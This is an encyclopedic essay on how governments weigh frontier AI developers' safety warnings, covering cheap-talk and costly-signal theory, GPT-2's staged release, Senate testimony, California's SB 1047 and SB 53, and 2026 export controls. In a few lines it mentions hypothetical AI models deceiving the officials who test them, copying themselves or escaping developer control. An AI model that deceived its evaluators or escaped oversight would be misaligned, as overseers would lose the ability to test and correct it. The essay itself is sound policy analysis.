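# Governments and safety-focused AI developers: lobbying, policy conflict and the credibility of warnings

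## Who the parties are and why a developer's warning is hard to judge

Frontier AI developers build models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. Some of them warn governments that these models, including their own, may cause serious harm, and ask for laws to limit them. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has done this most consistently, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done it on and off. Governments have ignored some of these warnings and passed laws in response to others. They have also bought and tested the models and, in 2026, barred one company from serving foreigners.

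A developer's warning is hard for officials to judge because the people who know most about what a model can do work for the company that sells it. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic also asked that governments get the legal power to block dangerous models. This could be an expert's report or an advertisement, and it may well be both. Outsiders can check only part of what Anthropic reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined the system card (the safety and capability report that a developer publishes about a model) for two later Claude models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results,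 partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

### Which companies the label fits

A safety-focused developer is a company that builds frontier models and publicly calls for binding limits on them, including its own. Making a voluntary pledge isn't enough, since the company can withdraw it, and neither is calling for rules that would apply only to competitors. The term describes what a company advocates and implies nothing about its conduct.

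Anthropic has proposed rules that would cover itself but not most of the industry. Its Advanced AI Framework, proposed in June (Anthropic, 2026), would apply to any developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train (a count of the arithmetic involved) and which either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish summaries of the results, engage an independent evaluator and secure their systems against theft, with fines that rise with global revenue. Anthropic had previously asked for less. Its head, Amodei, explains in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023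 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the risks would take, so it supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that make developers disclose their safety procedures.

OpenAI fits the description of a safety-focused developer in some years and not in others. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described how the leading companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. By June 2026, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) supported a federal law that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. Three months later its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned.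 He admitted that OpenAI was now backing some state bills it had earlier declined to endorse. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal. That seems fair for 2025 and 2026 as a whole but too strong for September alone, given the June agenda. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* had also reported earlier that OpenAI endorsed mandatory third-party audits in Illinois, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, one of its critics.

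Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to classify. Both publish safety documents about their frontier models, and *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines these alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But a company can publish a careful safety report without asking legislatures for anything. In 2025 Google signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and Meta declined to. This shows a difference in their attitudes to regulators, but it doesn't make either company a campaigner for binding limits. On this evidence, neither qualifies as a safety-focused developer, regardless of the quality of its safety work.

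### What each side can do to the other

The US government has more tools. As a customer, it can withhold contracts. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a national security directive of 5 June 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The government can go further and declare a company a supply chain risk, which excludes it from defense work. The Department of Defense did this to Anthropic in early 2026. Drew's *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would sue.

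Government testing of AI models has so far been mostly voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examine models, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 called on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days before general release. Congress had not passed a federal framework by September, so the binding laws came from the states. Legislators and regulators can also investigate by holding hearings and demanding documents.

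Governments can also use export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. An emergency export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simula notes that Anthropic shut both models down for all users worldwide to be sure of complying. Sometimes officials make a request instead of issuing an order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos.

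Developers have information that officials lack, and they employ many of the people who could interpret it. They also decide who gets access to a model. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview while offering the model only to selected technology partners. Developers can also spend money on politics, and lobbying reportedly cut the testing period in the June executive order from 90 days to 30. Finally, they can set usage restrictions, which are terms that forbid certain uses of a model. Anthropic's restrictions were behind its dispute with the Pentagon.

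A developer that warns an official is usually also bargaining with that official over contracts, access or law. Economists have studied communication between parties in this position for about half a century.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the listener cannot verify and that brings the speaker no direct penalty or reward. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. It proves that when their interests differ, the sender in equilibrium never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it. How much the receiver learns depends on how closely their interests agree. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the sender can reveal everything if the two have common interests, but the talk conveys no information if their interests are strictly opposed.

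In a simple example, a model's danger lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The official wants the strictness of regulation to match the danger. The company always wants it stricter by 0.1, perhaps because rules would hurt its rivals more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets. If the official took precise reports at face value, the company would add 0.1 to each, and the official would soon stop believing them. The company can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The official then sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the company wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting which side of 0.3 the danger is on.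 If the company's bias grows to 0.25, even these two messages stop being credible and the official learns nothing.

How much an official should learn from a warning also depends on the direction of the company's bias. In the example, "high" covers seven tenths of the scale, so a warning is vague. If the company instead wanted regulation laxer by 0.1, "high" would cover only dangers above 0.7, and the official would learn much more from a warning. The direction of the bias depends on whether the company expects to gain or lose from regulation, which its critics and defenders dispute.

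### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described how an action can support a claim that others cannot check directly. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but if a degree is easier for able people to get, it is evidence of ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a recent study of hiring and entrepreneurship, makes the same point that signals are informative because the knowledge and effort behind them come more easily to some people than to others. Applied to AI, a costly signal is an act that supports a claim because it would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe the claim. Spending a large sum does not support a company's claim if the company would have spent it anyway.

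Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought the idea to AI policy. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.) They stress the price that a sender pays for backing down, and they sort costly signals into four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release. Anthropic once tied its hands with a pledge to pause development under certain conditions, and in 2026 it loosened the knot, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes.
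- Sunk costs fall due at the start and never come back. The CSET examples are licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, and go on falling due. Long-term verification of AI systems is one example. The brief puts Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model here, because the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back. Research into interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, may pay for itself if customers prefer such models, and that makes it weaker evidence of concern.

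The Claude case also shows how much of the evidence comes from the developer giving the warning. NDTV reported that Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of setting off an arms race. Claude came out in March 2023, and he said Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the delay. The delay is a matter of record, but the evidence for the motive is mainly his word.

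Stopping altogether would presumably be the costliest signal. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, argued against it, saying that if the company stopped training frontier models while others continued, it would have no real credibility to talk about risks. He was using "credibility" in a different sense from Spence's. Officials want a witness to be both sincere and knowledgeable. A company that gave up its business over a danger would leave little doubt about its sincerity, but within a year or so it would know less about the newest models.

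Verification can also make a warning easier to judge, and it does not require the speaker to sacrifice anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", where a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. A test by UK AISI or CAISI brings a developer's claim somewhat closer to verifiable disclosure, though the developer can still withhold information about anything that wasn't tested.

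### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference between cheap and costly warnings. All the numbers here are invented. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. The developer would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because warnings bring attention and cost little. After hearing one, the official should believe in the danger with probability

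(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

Now suppose the developer does something expensive, such as keeping a finished model off the market. It would do so with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and only 0.05 if it were not. Then the answer is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 53%.

Even when the danger is real, a developer is less likely to make a large sacrifice than to issue a warning that requires little sacrifice. But the large sacrifice is stronger evidence of danger, because it is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, while the warning is only one and a half times as likely.

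An official's conclusion also depends on their starting estimate. An official who began at 1% would end at about 9% after the costly act, and one who began at 50% would end at about 91%, so two reasonable people can see the same sacrifice and still disagree about whether to legislate.

### Self-interest cuts both ways

Most arguments about a developer's motives concern the 0.6 chance that it would warn even if there were no danger. One reason to put that chance high is that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk partly as "a positioning statement". Rules may also burden smaller rivals more than the company that asks for them, which is the main concern behind the charge of regulatory capture. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company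 that asks for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. Someone convinced by these arguments might raise the 0.6 to 0.9, in which case the official would learn nothing from the warning.

The 0.6 may also be too high, because warnings can hurt the company that issues them. They can frighten customers and investors, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings can also invite government control, since a company that describes its model as a national security matter gives the government a reason to treat it as one. If the 0.6 were really 0.1, the same warning would raise the official's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 50%. But fear of these consequences may also keep a company quiet about a danger it does see, so the 0.9 may be too high as well.

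Costs are also hard to judge from outside, and an act that looks costly can end up benefiting the company. Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon put government business at risk, yet Axios reported that the standoff helped drive a spike in usage that briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store. This doesn't prove that Anthropic expected the spike, but a company that had seen it happen once might take a similar stand with less conviction. If the 0.05 in the example is raised to 0.25 for that reason, the official's estimate after the costly act is 18% instead of 53%.

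Support for legislation needs the same scrutiny. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills made little progress. A developer gives up little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does. It could lose a great deal by endorsing a government's power to block its next model, but only if a legislature acts on the proposal.

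### Three questions that people run together

People debating a developer's warning often shift between asking whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the proposed rule is good, though each question needs its own evidence.

A costly signal is evidence that a company believes its own warning. It is evidence that the warning is true only to the extent that the company understands the danger. A company can give up revenue over a danger it honestly overestimates, and in the worked example such honest mistakes are part of the 0.05. Finding out whether a warning is true requires looking at tests, incidents and outside replication. A company can also give a true warning for cynical reasons. If it warns of cyberattacks to impress investors, and its model can in fact break into hospital computer systems, the hospitals still need protecting.

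According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argue that the companies want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. If they are right, that is a strong objection to the rules and a reason to doubt the companies' motives, but it isn't evidence about whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon. Lehane responds to the objection by proposing that the requirements apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and spare startups. Whether they would spare startups in practice depends on how they are drafted.

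People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about how to regulate it. In its June agenda, OpenAI accepts preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, for frontier-safety laws once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic accepts it only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. Opposing a bill also doesn't show that a company doubts its own warnings. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons that could threaten millions, but still saw a high risk that laws written so early would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers.

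## 2019 to 2023: withheld models, requests for licensing and voluntary commitments

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products to sell, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but also withheld the dataset and the training code.

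OpenAI hedged its warning more than the warning's later reputation suggests. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, and acknowledged that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to give people time to discuss what such systems might do. It asked governments only to consider monitoring AI's capabilities and social effects more systematically.

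Many researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as publicity. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), reported a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking media hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging release, described jokes on Reddit and a flurry of press coverage about research that was "too dangerous to release". Others were impressed by the model. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching his own dialogue model's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and said GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

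The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a better objection than the charge of hype. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. That criticism holds whatever OpenAI's motives were, and OpenAI could answer it by collecting evidence.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

Over the next nine months OpenAI released the model in four sizes, ending with the largest in November 2019, while outside partners studied the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents this "staged release" as the plan from the start. MIT Technology Review describes it as a change of position in May. That fits the February announcement better, because OpenAI had promised then only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

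OpenAI reported in November that its partners had found some grounds for concern. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so releasing the largest model seemed to add little risk. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist causes. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the lab judged too low to rely on alone.

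OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They had found people discussing misuse on public forums and believed that media attention to the launch had prompted this, which suggests that a public warning can lead people to consider misuse. Withholding the model could not have worked for long in any case, because students at Brown University had already published a similar one, partly to show that it was feasible.

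The original worry may still have been reasonable despite these findings. OpenAI was watching public forums, where it could not expect to see governments or sophisticated criminals, and for most of the period few outsiders had the full model. But OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was weak evidence that it believed its own warning, because it gave up no sales and got a great deal of attention, though it lost some goodwill among researchers. The tactic also depended on keeping the model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

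Three of the seven people who signed the February announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic presented itself as a safety research organization that would also build frontier models. It soon withheld a model, the first Claude. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it wrote that it had used the model for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available systems narrowed. Anthropic gave this explanation within a year of the decision, while Dario Amodei's remarks about an arms race came later. Anthropic did little to publicize the decision in 2022, so a wish for publicity explains it less well than it explains the handling of GPT-2.

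### Altman asks for licenses

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that companies should need a government license to build the most powerful models. When Senator Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman outlined a plan, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit compliance.

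Altman wanted to spare startups, individual researchers and open-source projects from licensing. He told Senator Ossoff that the easiest way to draw the line would be by the amount of computing that goes into a model, but that he preferred to name dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He told Senator Hirono that the license was for future systems, since the models of 2023 did not require a new licensing agency. The proposal would therefore have placed no burden on the products OpenAI was then selling, although it could have placed a heavy one on later products.

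Senator Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Graham compared AI to nuclear power and liked the idea of a license that an agency could take away. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency. After the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" and praised his "actual actions".

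Blumenthal's enthusiasm had a lot to do with social media. He said at the start of the hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on that technology and must not fail again (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). This was a reasonable argument for acting early, but it wasn't evidence that Altman was right about AI. Altman said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. The testing was better evidence of his sincerity than his willingness to testify, though the senators had only his description of it.

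Others at the hearing had doubts. Kennedy worried that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly, and Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than for the models themselves. In *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, O'Brien (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

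*Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that nobody had explained how licensing would work, that it might entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to build their own models, and that a system dangerous enough to worry about might deceive the officials testing it. The complaint about missing detail was fair, as Altman had offered to send senators his list of tests later. His proposed exemption for small developers only partly answers the worry about startups, because he also said that the computing threshold might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient, and the rules could then apply to smaller companies.

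Altman was also vague about what he feared. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not answered the question. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

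On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The academics' signatures mattered most, because Bengio, for example, could hardly have signed to advertise a product. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism and asked for no particular law. People who disagreed about all of those could therefore sign it, but it gave officials no guidance on what to do, even if they fully agreed with it.

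Altman did not stick to his request for licenses. Fortune (2025) reported that when he testified in the Senate again in May 2025, he said he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### Amodei's forecast

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told the same subcommittee about a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. According to *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), some steps in making biological weapons require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the models of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years (mid-2025 to mid-2026), Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if developers and governments did not put appropriate guardrails in place. Many more people could then carry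 out a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei was forecasting what models would be able to do, not predicting an attack, and he attached a condition about guardrails. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes the forecast without that condition. The condition makes the forecast hard to score, because a 2026 without an attack could mean that the danger never arrived or that the guardrails worked.

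Amodei based his extrapolation on growth in computing. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or anywhere from 32-fold over two years to 8,000-fold over three. Even the low figure is large, but it measures what goes into a model, and he offered little argument in his testimony for how much input it takes to get from patchy help with biology to complete help. He described the study itself only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing. That was a sensible precaution with information about weapons, but it left the public unable to check the claim.

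He went further than Altman in openly accepting that strict standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development". Under his proposal, new models would have to pass safety tests during training and before release, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, would oversee the process. He also asked for tighter control of the chip supply chain and for cybersecurity standards that would bind Anthropic itself.

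Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described senators from both parties as alarmed. In September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework that included a licensing body. There was less enthusiasm for regulation in the House, where Frank Lucas told a Science Committee hearing in October that rushing to regulate could damage innovation and American leadership (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, 2023).

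### LeCun, Ng and the defenders of open models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the language models of 2023 were far too limited to endanger humanity, and in June he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". In October he accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source models and were stoking fear of extinction to get rules against those models. LeCun also signed an open letter, organized by Mozilla, arguing that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine it.

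Hassabis denied that he was seeking regulatory capture and said that work on the dangers of very capable systems had to start before those systems existed. Altman had already proposed his exemption for open-source projects. Amodei, however, listed open-source models, if they became powerful enough, among the things that bad actors might repurpose, and he wanted tests for all new and more powerful models. Such tests would be especially onerous for open-weight developers, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Open-source advocates therefore had reason to think the proposals threatened them, whatever the proposers' motives. LeCun had an interest too, as Meta published open-weight models.

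Amodei had anticipated the simpler question of why anyone should build the technology if its dangers were so severe. He answered that the benefits could be profound, that stopping in the United States would hand the technology to adversaries, and that developing safety techniques required working with powerful models. The last two answers are weaker than they look because any company that trusts itself more than its rivals could give them.

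### Promises, a reporting duty and testing bodies

The White House moved faster than Congress. On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the document set no penalty for breaking them. Four days later, Amodei told the Senate that legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory and requiring models to pass them.

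Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, made part of this a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they were protecting it, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered those that could help non-experts with biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. These dangers closely matched the companies' warnings. Probably no model then in existence exceeded the general threshold, and the order gave officials no power to block a release. Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Biden was stretching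 a defense-production law to regulate software.

Two days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States announced its own within NIST, the agency that Amodei had recommended in July. In another voluntary commitment, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release.

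The period produced promises, a reporting duty and two testing bodies, but no federal statute. Because the reporting duty rested on an executive order, a later president could cancel it without asking Congress, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. Both testing bodies survived and took their current names, UK AISI and CAISI, later in 2025.

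## 2024 to 2026: the fight over state laws and federal override

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, while Congress was still holding hearings. The bill turned the general appeals for regulation made in 2023 into specific duties, backed by fines. Companies that had made those appeals now had to decide whether to support the bill.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or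 nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, and other comparably grave harms. The bill required an outside auditor to check compliance every year from 2026.

SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model covered. The bill was still milder than the licensing that Altman had proposed to the Senate, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and been held accountable afterwards, without needing an official's approval before release.

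### What Anthropic wanted changed

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill, but would if the legislature adopted all of the amendments Anthropic proposed. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for testing and safeguarding its models, and had still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It expected a new state agency with no experience of building such models to do worse.

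Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own protocols, and the state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company had no protocol, lied about it or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist.

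Accepting liability for other people's crimes is a real concession. But deterrence is poorly suited to the dangers Anthropic described, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and damages cannot undo deaths. A better argument for the amendments is that nobody knew in 2024 which precautions worked. That argument weakens with time, and Anthropic itself thought detailed rules might make sense within two or three years.

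The legislature accepted some of the requests and refused others. SB 53, which California passed a year later, came closer to what Anthropic had asked for.

| Provision | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Replaced it with a nine-member board and an existing agency | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
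| Identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Uniform prices for computing and models | Remove | Removed | None |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Remove | Kept | Cover only staff who handle safety risks |
| Quality of the protocol as a factor in liability | Add | Added | None |
| Penalties before any harm | Only for a missing or false protocol, or imminent danger | Fines on developers mainly for harm or imminent danger, but court orders for any violation | Fines for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow one's own framework |

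Anthropic also failed to remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms". On 21 August Anthropic (2024) nevertheless wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Amodei, who signed the letter, still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the state's rules for auditors might distract them from the main dangers. He agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter but doubted that Congress would act in time, and it did not act in the next two years.

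### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle dangers such as biological weapons, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. He accepted state laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

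Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true. Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the safety protocols, but he didn't argue that the protocols, the audits or the duty to withhold a dangerous model were unworkable.

Altman had asked the Senate for a federal agency, so OpenAI could say it had always wanted federal rules. But the federal measures Kwon offered as an alternative were Biden's executive order, the companies' voluntary commitments and bills that Congress had not passed. Trump cancelled the executive order five months later.

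Kwon also cited Representative Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would refuse to release models in California. Her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, referred to Meta's decision not to release one of its Llama models in the European Union, a precedent for withholding a product over regulation. Lofgren did support some of the bill's provisions. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed both companies as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as cautious supporters.

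Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that California had no role in addressing dangers to national security. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

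The first half of this complaint is a reason to cover more models rather than none. Newsom also dropped his objection to the threshold a year later, when he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The burden on companies above the threshold had changed, which suggests that it mattered more to him than the veto message implied. He had a stronger point when he asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, because much of the evidence in 2024 still came from developers' private studies.

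### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened academics and industry experts to draft a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

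- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

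A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for ignoring the company's own framework, but it cannot reject a weak framework or block a release. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

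Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, shortly before the legislature passed it. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that no other major AI company supported it publicly. Anthropic would have to change little to comply because, as the company acknowledged, the law required what it and several rivals already did. It argued that the law would still matter, since competition might otherwise tempt developers to disclose less.

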